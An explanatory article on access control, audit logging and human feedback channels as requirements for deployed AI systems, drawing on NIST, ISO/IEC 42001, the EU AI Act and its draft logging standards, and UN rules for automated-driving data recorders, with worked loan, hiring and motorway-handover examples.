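# Access control, audit logging and human feedback channels as requirements for deployed AI systems

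## What the three requirements are and why they are asked for together

Access control, audit logging and human feedback channels are three safeguards that laws, technical standards and security guidance require of AI systems in use. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine which people or programs may read, change or operate a given resource. Audit logging is the recording of events in a system, usually automatically and with timestamps. A human feedback channel is a way for people who use, oversee or are affected by an AI system to report, correct or contest what it does, and to reach someone who can act on it. None of the three began with AI. The EU AI Act requires versions of all three for high-risk systems, and sector rules and voluntary frameworks elsewhere contain similar provisions.

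When a bank uses software to score loan applications, the company that developed the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider. The bank is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority in its business. A loan applicant is an affected person because the system produces an output about her, even though she never logs in to the tool and may not know it exists. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, makes the same distinction between "end users" and affected individuals, who do not necessarily interact with the system. A feedback button inside the tool is therefore available to the loan officer but not to the applicant.

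### Access control, step by step

Suppose the loan officer opens her application. He identifies himself by typing a user name, which is only a claim. The system authenticates the claim by checking something only he should have, such as a password or a code from his phone. It then authorises or refuses his request. For example, officers at his branch may be allowed to read the score but not to change the cut-off below which the tool recommends refusal. Finally, the system records the request and the result, even when it refuses, because a run of refused requests is often an early sign that someone is probing.

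Programs go through the same steps. The service that fetches the applicant's history from a credit bureau has its own account and permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, calls whatever holds permissions a "principal" and defines it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Shared accounts weaken that accountability. If six officers use one login, the permission check still works, but the record shows only the login, not which officer used it.

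Two more of their principles apply to the authorisation step. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Under fail-safe defaults, nobody has access until a rule grants it, which makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permissions tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person complains at once, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed during normal use.

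Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The scoring tool needs to read an applicant's income but not change it. An engineer from the provider may need administrator rights only on the night of an update. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error, and that it shortens the investigation when someone misuses a privilege because auditors have fewer programs to examine.

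The bank has to protect its model data, logs and control interfaces. Model data consists of the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the training data and inputs such as payslips. The main worry is theft or leakage, though someone could also do harm by quietly altering the training data. Logs contain copies of applicants' details, so few people should be able to read them. They are also evidence, so nobody whose conduct they record should be able to change them. Control interfaces let people configure, override, pause or stop the system. In the bank, these are the cut-off setting, the officer's override button and the switch that takes scoring offline. A control interface fails if an outsider can operate it or if the responsible person cannot reach it in time.

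Permissions don't stop authorized users from misusing their access, and this gap matters more for AI than for most software. NIST's list of common security concerns includes the theft of models and training data "through AI system endpoints", the ordinary connections customers use to query a system. A business partner authorized to submit applications could submit a hundred thousand of them and build a copy of the model from the answers. Each request would pass the permission check, so only someone who reviewed the record of all the requests would notice the copying.

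### From a log to an audit trail

A log is a list of events. An audit trail is a set of linked log entries from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what did something, when and with what authority. Suppose the scoring tool's log records that application 4471 received 540 points at 10:42 on Wednesday, and the bank's loan system records in its own log that it refused the application at 10:50. A third log, kept by the system that manages settings, shows that a branch manager raised the cut-off from 520 to 550 on Monday. An outsider can explain the refusal only by combining the three entries, which requires a common application number and clocks that agree. The applicant would have passed the week before, and the next question is whether the manager had the authority to raise the cut-off.

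TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade guide for heads of security, recommends that each log entry include the user or AI agent that initiated the action (an AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by calling tools and acting on other systems), the model version and its policy settings, the time, the input, the output, the data and tools that the model used, any intervention by a human operator, and whether the action succeeded. Of these, the model version is the one that a conventional log would lack. The same application can get a different score after an update, so nobody can work out how the system was functioning on the day without knowing the version. Standards call being able to work this out traceability. The guide also lists the model's reasoning, which is much harder to log. A system can store the explanation that accompanied a score, but a log cannot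 show whether that explanation describes what actually produced the score.

### Four kinds of feedback channel

A user report comes from someone who operates the tool. The loan officer notices that scores for self-employed applicants look odd and tells the bank's technical team or the provider. His report may improve the tool later, but it does not change the case he is handling. An override is a human decision that replaces or cancels the system's output in a particular case, as when the officer or his supervisor approves the loan despite the score. An appeal comes from the affected person, who wants an answer about her own case and often has a right to one. A disclosure comes from someone who knows of a fault but has no ordinary place to report it, such as a university researcher who has found a way to trick the tool, or an employee of the provider who believes the company is ignoring a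 defect. That person may fear dismissal or a lawsuit, and needs a way to report the fault without going through the manager responsible.

These channels fail when reports go unread, or when appeals are decided using the same score and get the same reply. They also fail when officers stop overriding the score because they must write a justification each time they depart from it but never when they follow it. Evidence on this last problem was thin when NIST published its framework. NIST called for further study of how far people are "empowered and incentivized to challenge AI system output", and suggested that it might be worth collecting data on how often and why they overrule deployed systems, which requires a log of overrides.

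Organisations most easily skip the part of the definition that requires feedback to reach a person able to act. Under State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026), an attachment to the state government's AI policy, the owner of an AI tool should continue using it only if they can promise that a person will read any complaint about a wrong or misleading output, and that the system will change if the same complaint keeps coming back. Where the risk is higher, Oregon also wants users to be able to take the matter to a human reviewer who will respond, with further requirements still in preparation as of June 2026. To find out whether such a promise holds, organisations can use the *Measure* chapter of the playbook that accompanies the NIST framework, which suggests collecting and reporting how long they take to respond to faults and how long they take to repair them.

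### How each depends on the others

Suppose the applicant appeals and the bank has kept no record of the inputs. A reviewer can run her details again, but the provider has since updated the model and the cut-off has moved, so the reviewer would be judging a different decision. The retention period, the time for which the bank keeps a log, therefore has to be longer than the time she has to complain. If branch staff can edit the log, it is very weak evidence of what they did. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that later changes are detectable, but somebody still has to control who writes to it.

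Access control depends on the record in turn, because permissions go stale. The engineer from the night of the update still has administrator rights in the autumn because nobody took them away, so the check works as designed and lets him in. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about a small-scale version of this problem, in which a system saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check while the underlying authority changes. They also observed that asking whether a user named O'Hara can reach a certain file leads to further questions, such as whether he can change the list of people who may reach it, or the list of people who may change that list. Somebody has to review permissions at intervals, using a record of who holds which rights and who has used them.

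Feedback also reveals faults that the logs don't flag. For example, a bank customer may find that a neighbour who works at her branch knows her salary. Nobody inside the bank would have raised this, since the neighbour may have had permission to open her file. Once she complains, the bank can check the access log to see whether the neighbour opened it.

Standard-setters and regulators justify the requirements on four grounds: security, accountability, learning after release, and redress. NIST considers a system secure if it maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. It also says accountability depends on transparency, which includes information on when, how and by whom deployment and end-user decisions were made. That information is available only if someone recorded it. Redress requires the same information, because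 a person who wants a wrong output corrected has to be able to find out what happened.

The reason most specific to AI is the need to keep learning about a system after its release. NIST explains that the failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict than those of traditional software, that testing is less developed, and that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance as the data or the world drifts away from what the model was trained on. myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3*, which reproduces NIST's playbook on this point, explains that many outcomes may not be visible to the people who build and deploy a system, who may therefore need to hear directly from users and affected groups. For example, a bank that lends to someone who then defaults learns that the score was too high, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, the mistake doesn't appear in its repayment data, and the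 applicant's appeal may be the only sign of it.

### Where the requirements come from

The access rules grew out of the time-sharing computers of the 1960s and 1970s, on which many people used one machine. *Security Design Principles* (2012), a retrospective, traces them to Multics, an early multi-user system. Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles from Multics in a 1974 article, which he and Michael Schroeder expanded the following year into a tutorial with eight. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of relying on a system to record breaches instead of preventing them. They compared this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage will alert the next legitimate user. They objected that computers usually suffer no physical damage and that a clever attacker can undo the records of tampering.

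A decade later the US military required records anyway, and required systems to protect them. The Department of Defense (1985), in *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book, graded computer systems by how far a buyer could trust them with sensitive information. Its lowest class with any access control, C1, was meant for cooperating users and required a login but no audit trail. The next class, C2, made users individually accountable. A C2 system had to be able to record logins, the opening and deletion of files, and the actions of operators and administrators. Each entry had to give the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. Login entries also had to give the terminal, and entries for opening or deleting a file had to give its name. Most of these fields are still in the modern list for AI systems. The system also had to protect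 the trail from modification and let only authorised people read it.

The audit requirement in C2 serves administrators and security officers, but it does not help people who think the stored data about them are wrong. The appeal comes more from administrative law and consumer protection than from computer security, which may partly explain why organisations often assign it to a different department.

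### Two voluntary frameworks

Organisations that want a general scheme for AI mostly encounter the requirements in one of two documents. The NIST framework sets out outcomes under four functions (govern, map, measure, manage), which NIST stresses are not a checklist. NIST is now revising it, partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The international alternative is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023). It specifies a management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in March 2026. An organisation that follows it need not apply every control in the standard's annex, but has to justify each inclusion or exclusion in a "statement of applicability".

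In 2023 NIST described evaluating its framework's effectiveness as future work, and ISO/IEC 42001 notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended effect. The NIST framework is most explicit about feedback, including appeals, and its list of outcomes does not mention logs. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control for event logs. Cyberday's *AI system recording of event logs*, a software vendor's paraphrase, describes this control as a duty to define the life-cycle stages at which logging runs and to keep logging on whenever the system is in operation.

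NIST's AI framework and the ISO/IEC standard both rely largely on general information security practice for access control. NIST refers readers to its Cybersecurity Framework, and in December 2025 it issued a preliminary draft that applies that framework to AI, as the National Law Review reported. The ISO/IEC column below follows a crosswalk, hosted by NIST, that matches NIST's AI framework to the final draft of the standard. Numbers beginning with B refer to the guidance on each control.

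| Requirement | NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | No outcome of its own. Section 3.3 defines security partly as preventing unauthorised access and use; MEASURE 2.7 covers the evaluation of security; MANAGE 2.4 covers responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system | No separate control in the crosswalk's entry for security. Nearest: B.3.2 (roles and responsibilities) and B.2.3 (alignment with other organisational policies) |
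| Audit logging | Indirect: MEASURE 2.4 (monitoring in production) and MANAGE 4.3 (tracking and documenting incidents and errors) | B.6.2.8 (recording of event logs) |
| Human feedback channels | GOVERN 5.1 and 5.2 (feedback from outside the team, and its use in design); MEASURE 3.3 (reporting problems and appealing outcomes); MANAGE 4.1 (user input, appeal and override) | B.8.3 (external reporting) and B.3.3 (reporting of concerns) |

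## The EU AI Act and its draft logging standards

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, but the EU AI Act of 2024 is a regulation that applies directly to providers and deployers, and national authorities can fine those who break it. Most of its duties concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as scoring loan applicants, filtering CVs and deciding who gets healthcare benefits. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and an AI system that serves as a safety component in a product covered by those laws is usually high-risk too. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, an article by a developer of log-signing software, puts the maximum fine for a large company at 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

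The logging duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet, so no authority has had to decide how much logging is enough. The duty was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the amended timetable, it applies to high-risk systems under Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to those under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

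### Who owes which duty

The provider owes most of the duties, since it alone can build recording and override functions into the system.

| Article | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Provider |
| 13 | Supply instructions for use, including how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Provider |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Provider |
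| 15 | Make the system accurate, robust and secure against attack | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release | Provider |
| 86 | Explain to an affected person, on request, what role the system played in a decision and the decision's main elements | Deployer |

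Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. Help Net Security reads this to mean that notes written by staff do not count, and that the record must run from deployment to decommissioning, across every release. The log must support three tasks, which VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association for electrical engineering, calls risk detection, post-market monitoring and operational oversight. Risk detection includes noticing a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original compliance assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The three tasks do not include helping an affected person contest an output, although a log kept for those tasks will often help with that too.

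Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs they control. In the earlier example, the bank keeps the logs if it runs the scoring tool on its own machines, and the provider keeps them if it hosts the tool. If each controls some of the logs, one part of the audit trail may be deleted before the other unless their contract sets a common retention period. Help Net Security adds that financial firms can keep their AI logs within the records they already maintain for their regulators.

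The AI Act also divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under the text reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, the provider must design the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* says overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. They should also be able to leave an output unused, override it, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The deployer must appoint people with the competence, training and authority to do all this. If nobody on shift has permission to override the system, the deployer has not met its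 duty, even though the provider may have met its own. Meeting these requirements does not show that human reviewers actually catch errors.

According to VDE, the deployer must also suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. Together with telling the provider and the authority about the fault, this is the Act's nearest equivalent to a user report that has consequences.

The Act has no general article on access control. Article 15 comes closest, since it requires providers to make their systems resistant to outsiders who try to alter how the systems are used, what they produce or how well they perform. This covers an attacker who poisons the training data, but it applies much less to a branch manager who has a login and raises a cut-off without authority. Decisions about which employees may read a log or change a setting are largely left to organisations and, in part, to the standards.

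Under Article 21, the national authorities that supervise AI systems on the market can, if they give reasons, require a provider to grant access to the automatically generated logs it controls. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with these authorities. For a bank's loan tool, that authority is normally the financial supervisor. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents. None of these articles gives affected people a right to read the logs. A loan applicant can complain to the authority, which can then request the logs, or ask the deployer for an explanation under Article 86.

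### The one use with a list of fields

The Act prescribes what a log must contain for a single use, remote biometric identification. This means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing biometric data such as facial images with a database. A police force that scans faces in a station against a watchlist is the obvious example. The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official online text, sets four minimum items:

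- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item refers to Article 14, which bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

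If officers stop the wrong person, an investigator can use these four items to establish that the cameras were running at the time, which watchlist was loaded, which image produced the match and who confirmed it. The list omits the model version, the similarity threshold above which the system reports a match, and images that matched nobody. Leaving out those images avoids storing the faces of thousands of passers-by, but it means that an investigator cannot use the minimum record to find out why the system missed someone on the watchlist. The general duty in Article 12 may require the model version anyway, since nobody can identify a substantial modification without it.

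### ISO/IEC 24970: what to log and how

For every other high-risk use, providers will look to the standards that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing to accompany the Act. Following them is voluntary, but if a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that complies with it gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities then start by assuming that the provider meets the matching requirement of the Act.

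Two logging standards, one international and one European, are meant to work together. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, an article in his newsletter on AI standards, explains that the international standard, from ISO and IEC, provides the technical specification, while the European standard maps it to the Act's legal requirements. The draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, went to a vote from November 2025 to February 2026, and Smith reported that it had reached the final-draft stage by June. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, now cites it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, alongside a final draft of the European edition.

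The draft groups the events that should trigger logging into three categories. Operational triggers are software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Monitoring triggers occur when a monitoring tool detects unwanted bias, inputs outside the domain for which the provider designed the system, inputs crafted to deceive the model, or model drift, which is a change in the model's performance as conditions move away from its training data. Human oversight triggers are manual interventions and audits.

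In CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European edition of the draft, a log entry can contain a timestamp, a source identifier naming the component or person that generated it, a code for the type of event, the payload (the data itself, such as inputs and outputs), and an indicator of severity or priority. The event codes include one for a user's override, so auditors can count overrides.

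Risk determines which events the system detects, which of them are relevant and which it logs. A provider might log inputs more often during a cyberattack, for example. The provider must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. It must also specify what the system does when the log's memory fills up, because a system that stops logging or overwrites its oldest entries without warning could lose records an investigator needs. The logging functions must allow links between entries to be traced, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible.

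The draft also sets rules for storage and access, according to VDE's summary. Organisations should keep logs long term only if they need them for regulatory or legal purposes, and should store those logs durably with secure backups. An officially adopted set of rules, called a governance scheme, determines who may read, write or delete log entries. Third parties may have access only if they hold the necessary permissions and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and deletion once they no longer need the logs. These rules apply ordinary access control to the log itself and fill in some of what Article 15 leaves open.

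### prEN 18229: traceability levels and human oversight

The draft European standard on logging is prEN 18229-1. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the standard's planned publication date, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. National standards bodies began a formal review of the draft on 28 May 2026, and ISS (2026), the Serbian standards institute, records a twelve-week ballot from that day. The committee can still change the text.

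The draft uses "traceability" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. For Article 12, it means being able to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from its logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and was working within its intended purpose. A hiring tool that applied its approved criteria to a job application would pass both checks, even if those criteria were unfair.

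How much traceability a system needs depends on what could go wrong. The provider evaluates the hazardous situations it has identified and uses a table of traceability levels to find the additional requirements. Under one row of the table, if the harm in any of those situations is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The Act instead sets a fixed minimum retention period of six months.

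The definition of harm covers both injury to health and interference with fundamental rights. Such interference can be economic or psychological, and it counts even if the person is unaware of it. The definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. For example, if a recruiter is supposed to review a batch of applications by Friday and nobody opens it, the system could log the missed review as an event.

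Human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, although an earlier plan described by VDE put it in part 1 with logging and transparency. DIN published the English text of part 3 in August 2026 and, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), accepts comments until 7 October 2026. DIN lists clauses on reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert comes in, and monitoring continuously. Other clauses cover cases in which no human could technically intervene in real time, the overseer's reaction time, overload, and testing for automation bias. The intervention functions are disregard, override, reverse (undoing something that has already happened) and transition to a safe state.

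Until the standards are final, providers have only interim advice. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, publishes a guide to human oversight. It describes the guide as not legally binding and intends to revise it as the standards develop.

### A rejected applicant

Suppose an employer buys a new hiring tool in 2028 and runs it on its own servers. The company that sells the tool is the provider, and the employer is the deployer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools usually work. The software extracts information from each CV, converts it into lists of numbers, scores it against the job description and ranks the applicants into a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. Annex III explicitly lists this use as high-risk. Article 6 exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions, but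 not systems that profile people, so the tool remains high-risk even though a recruiter makes the final decision.

On 16 January 2029 the tool scores an application and leaves the applicant off the shortlist. An entry in the form of the ISO/IEC draft might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2029-01-16T10:42:07+01:00 |
| Source identifier | Shortlisting module, tool version 4.2.1 |
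| Event code | Inference: applicant not shortlisted |
| Payload | Application 20817; vacancy 331; score 0.61; cut-off 0.65; settings file 12; language model version as reported by its supplier; reference number of the stored CV |
| Severity | Routine |

The payload contains a reference to the CV instead of a copy, which keeps the applicant's personal details in one place. The severity is routine because nothing malfunctioned, so no alert reached the recruiter. A different entry at 16:05 records that he closed the vacancy and confirmed all 212 rejections in one action.

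The software company is least able to vouch for the language model version, because it did not build the model and relies on the supplier to announce changes. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's compliance and software teams to develop their questions for providers, identify this dependence as a problem. The company that assembles the hiring tool is responsible for compliance, but it may lack the technical information it needs from the model's supplier to prove that it complies.

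In July the employer's clean-up routine deletes all entries more than six months old. In September the applicant, who had spent two years caring for her father, reads that the tool marks down people with gaps in their employment, and she complains. She can still request an explanation under Article 86, and the employer has to give one. The employer can describe how the tool generally works and what the recruiter remembers, but it cannot show her score, the cut-off that day or the settings in force. As in the bank example, nobody can properly review the original decision.

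It is unclear whether the employer broke the law in July. Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. An authority could argue that six months is too short for hiring because rejected applicants often learn late, if ever, why they were rejected. The employer would reply that data-protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary, and that it met the only numerical minimum the Act sets for keeping logs.

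Under the draft rule, the outcome depends on an assessment the software company made before it sold the tool. The company should have identified unfair rejection as a hazardous situation, since discrimination in hiring interferes with a fundamental right. It then had to decide whether the harm was irreversible, a word the draft's definitions do not cover. The vacancy went to someone else in February, and the applicant cannot get back those months of work and seniority, but a court can award compensation and the employer can consider her for the next vacancy. If the company classified the harm as irreversible, the logs would have had to exist in September. Otherwise, this row of the table would not have extended the six months.

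The rule has two practical weaknesses. The software company sets the retention period but the employer runs the clean-up routine, so the rule only works if the instructions for use state the longer period and someone changes the default. The rule also has no obvious end point for an applicant who never finds out. A sensible employer might keep the entries until the time limit for discrimination claims under national law expires, which would at least give it a date it could justify.

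### Purposes instead of events

Help Net Security mainly criticizes Article 12 for giving providers three purposes for logging but no required fields or format. Two companies selling similar hiring tools could keep very different records and both claim to comply. One might log every score with its cut-off and version, while the other might log only errors and logins and argue that a normal rejection is not an event relevant to risk.

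The argument against a fixed list of events to log is that it would fit few systems. The list for biometric identification, for example, would not suit a hiring tool, which has no watchlist, or a system that flags tumours on scans, which has no start and end of use in the same sense. The drafters of ISO/IEC 24970 write that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and that which events are relevant changes with needs and conditions. They also note that logging costs money and can slow a system down. A list written in 2024 would probably have omitted some of the tool calls that AI agents now make, and a list long enough to cover every system would have forced many providers to collect personal data that nobody needed.

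That is a good argument against listing events, but a weaker one against listing fields. The Orange Book's few required fields applied to very different computers. A short list of required fields for AI could add the system's version, the output and any human intervention, and would suit most of the uses in Annex III. The ISO/IEC draft comes close to this, but it only recommends timestamps, and it lists five parts that an entry "can include". In VDE's summary, the information that logs must capture mostly concerns errors: error codes, failed operations, retry attempts, escalation and recovery. The applicant's rejection was not an error in that sense, so her score would be logged only if the provider chose to log the outcomes of requests in full.

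The strongest check on a company's decision about which events to log is the duty to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. A company that logged only errors and logins would have to write down why it considered rejected applications irrelevant to risk, and an authority could read the justification. Part 1 of the European draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. If complaints about career gaps kept arriving, the company would find it hard to keep its original choice.

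### Logs that someone can edit

Article 12 does not require a log to be tamper-proof, or even tamper-evident. Help Net Security argues that if someone could alter a log undetected and its keeper cannot show that this did not happen, the log has no value as evidence. It proposes having a signing service issue a cryptographically signed receipt for each action, using a secret key that the AI agent does not hold. Each signature incorporates the previous one, so the receipts form a chain, and the service stores them where the agent cannot reach them. If someone later changes the score of application 20817 from 0.61 to 0.51, for example, the signature no longer matches the entry, and anyone who checks can see the break in the chain.

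The author is building a product of this kind, and "zero" is an exaggeration. Auditors and courts regularly weigh business records that an employee could have changed, using backups, access records and testimony to decide how far to believe them. The argument is stronger when the party keeping the log is also the one whose conduct is in dispute, as the employer is here. Even then, a chain of signatures proves only that nobody altered the entries after signing. It cannot reveal an event the system never recorded or a false value entered before signing. After the July deletion, surviving receipts would prove that an entry had existed, but nobody could recover her score from them.

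Auditing practice goes further than the Act on protecting logs from tampering. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's duties down into checks that an assessor can carry out, one of which is to confirm that the system records actions and decisions in tamper-evident logs. This check comes from an audit manual by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, not from the wording of the Act. The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to identify what they need to protect the integrity of their logs, and mentions checking that nobody has tampered with the data as something logging can include. Part 1 of the European draft has a clause on log protection. A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 12 with a plain text file, but would then struggle to persuade an assessor using a checklist like the one in Buscemi and colleagues'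 paper.

### What a complete log leaves open

Suppose the employer had kept and signed every log entry. The applicant's lawyer now asks whether a human could have intervened before the rejection took effect. The log records that the recruiter confirmed 212 rejections at 16:05, but not whether he had the authority to put the applicant back on the shortlist or any time to do so before the emails went out.

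Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives a test for when a record can settle a question like this. A record can settle a yes-or-no question about specific events only if some procedure, using the record alone, returns the correct answer in every case within scope. For example, two employers could have identical logs, but at one, recruiters can reinstate any applicant, while at the other, only a department head can, and she was on leave that week. The correct answers for the two employers differ, so no procedure that uses only the log can be right about both.

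Janssen concludes that, for this class of findings, a record needs a typing and a relation as well as a list of events. The typing labels each event with a legally relevant category, such as "decision with significant effect on a person". The relation is what the answer depends on, such as who held authority at that moment or how long the window for intervention lasted. In the hiring case, the employer would have to record the recruiter's permissions on 16 January and when the emails went out, and link both to the rejection. Likewise, checking whether a delegated permission was still valid when someone used it requires records of when it was granted and revoked, as well as of its use.

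Janssen presents the test as necessary but not sufficient. An employer can mislabel events, and a recruiter with full authority and a whole day to act may still approve everything without looking. The test also leaves out findings about patterns across many decisions, such as fairness. The applicant's own entry could never prove that the tool marks down carers as a group, because an investigator would need the scores of many applicants and some information about their career gaps.

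The evidence for the test is one author's logical argument. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three expert panels try to answer the same questions. One panel would use a plain log, one a log with added links between events, and one a record with both links and legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about how events relate, the criterion would be wrong or trivial for that setting. The July 2026 version of the report does not include results. Janssen also concedes that the criterion would be trivial if the records in use already contained what it requires.

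The draft standards would supply part of this record. The code for an override event is the right kind of label, and the rule on tracing links between entries could cover the link between a permission and a decision if the provider judged that link necessary to manage risk. Part 3 has clauses on reaction time and on whether real-time intervention is technically possible, which are close to the facts the applicant's lawyer needs. Janssen reads the Act cautiously and bases his argument on Article 14, without claiming that Article 12 requires such a record. He argues that an employer that cannot answer the lawyer's question has no evidence that effective oversight of that decision was possible.

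## Recorders in automated cars and the Tesla crash data

The EU AI Act leaves providers to work out which events their systems should log, but UN Regulation No. 157 lists the events to log for automated lane keeping systems. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that such a system controls the car's steering and speed for extended periods on motorway-type roads, driving in place of the driver. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register (2020).

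Every car with such a system must carry a recorder, which the regulation calls a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. The manufacturer must show a designated testing body that the recorder meets the requirements before an authority approves the model.

### What the recorder must store

The current text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) lists sixteen kinds of event. A transition demand is a signal telling the driver to take over, and a minimum risk manoeuvre is the automatic stop that follows if the driver doesn't.

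| Subject | Events the recorder must store |
|---|---|
| Who is driving | Activation; deactivation, with the driver's action that caused it (off switch, steering, accelerating or braking) |
| Requests to take over | Transition demand, with one of eight reasons: planned event, unplanned event, driver unavailable, driver out of the seat or unbuckled, system failure, braking, accelerating, use of the indicator |
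| Limits on the driver | Reduction or suppression of the driver's input |
| Emergencies and faults | Start and end of an emergency manoeuvre; start of a minimum risk manoeuvre; severe failure of the system; severe failure of the vehicle |
| Crashes | Detected collision; trigger of the event data recorder, a separate device that stores data from around the time of a crash |
| Lane changes | Start, end and abandonment of a lane change; start and end of an intentional lane crossing |

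The recorder has to keep a routine lane change only if something went wrong shortly afterwards, such as a collision within 30 seconds.

Each entry consists of a flag for the event, the reason where the list gives one, the date, and the time to the second with its time zone. The time must be accurate to within one second. If two events fall in the same second, the entries must show which came first. It must also be possible to identify the software version that was in the car at the time.

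The regulation sets no minimum storage capacity and only requires the manufacturer to document the capacity it chose. A full recorder overwrites its oldest entries first. UNECE notes in a footnote that its working party was considering 2,500 timestamps, meant to correspond to six months of use, or about 14 a day. A driver who switches the system on and hands back control six times a day would typically leave eighteen entries and fill the memory in under five months. The record of a minor scrape could then be overwritten before anyone makes a claim, though the record of a serious crash would probably survive because the car stops being driven.

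The regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation", gives erasure as an example of manipulation, and leaves the method of protection to the manufacturer. Entries must remain retrievable in any vehicle even if the main power supply has failed, and in an ordinary car they must also remain retrievable after an impact as severe as those in the UN's crash tests.

National and regional law decides who may read the data, and the regulation covers only how. They read it through the standard diagnostic port that garages use, in a standardised form, with instructions from the manufacturer. If a country does not allow the readout after a crash to identify the car or its owner, the readout omits the date and time and gives only the interval between each event and the crash recorder's trigger.

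The driver also cannot activate lane keeping unless the recorder works, and if the recorder fails on the road, the system has to ask the driver to take over immediately. Article 12 of the EU AI Act has no such rule, so a hiring tool whose log has stopped could go on rejecting applicants until somebody noticed.

### A handover, entry by entry

Suppose a woman is driving on a motorway at 100 km/h. She switches lane keeping on at 17:40 and starts watching a film on the car's screen. At 18:02 the system detects that roadworks have closed her lane. It shows a warning, sounds an alarm and switches off the film, but keeps driving. Within four seconds it has to make the warning stronger and add something she can feel, such as a vibration. After seven seconds she looks up and steers into the next lane, which overrides the system and switches it off.

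| Time | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 17:40:05 | Activation | |
| 18:02:10 | Transition demand | Unplanned event |
| 18:02:17 | Deactivation | Override by steering |

If she hadn't responded, the system could have begun a minimum risk manoeuvre at 18:02:20, since the regulation gives the driver at least ten seconds unless there is a severe failure. It would have switched on the hazard lights and braked gently, taking at least seven seconds to stop from that speed. The recorder would have stored the start of the manoeuvre, but the regulation doesn't list its end as an event to record, so the record need not show when the car stopped.

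Even a closed list leaves the manufacturer some choices. During a handover, the system may also switch off when the driver simply takes hold of the wheel and the system detects that she is attentive. None of the four listed reasons for deactivation quite describes this.

### What the entries can and cannot settle

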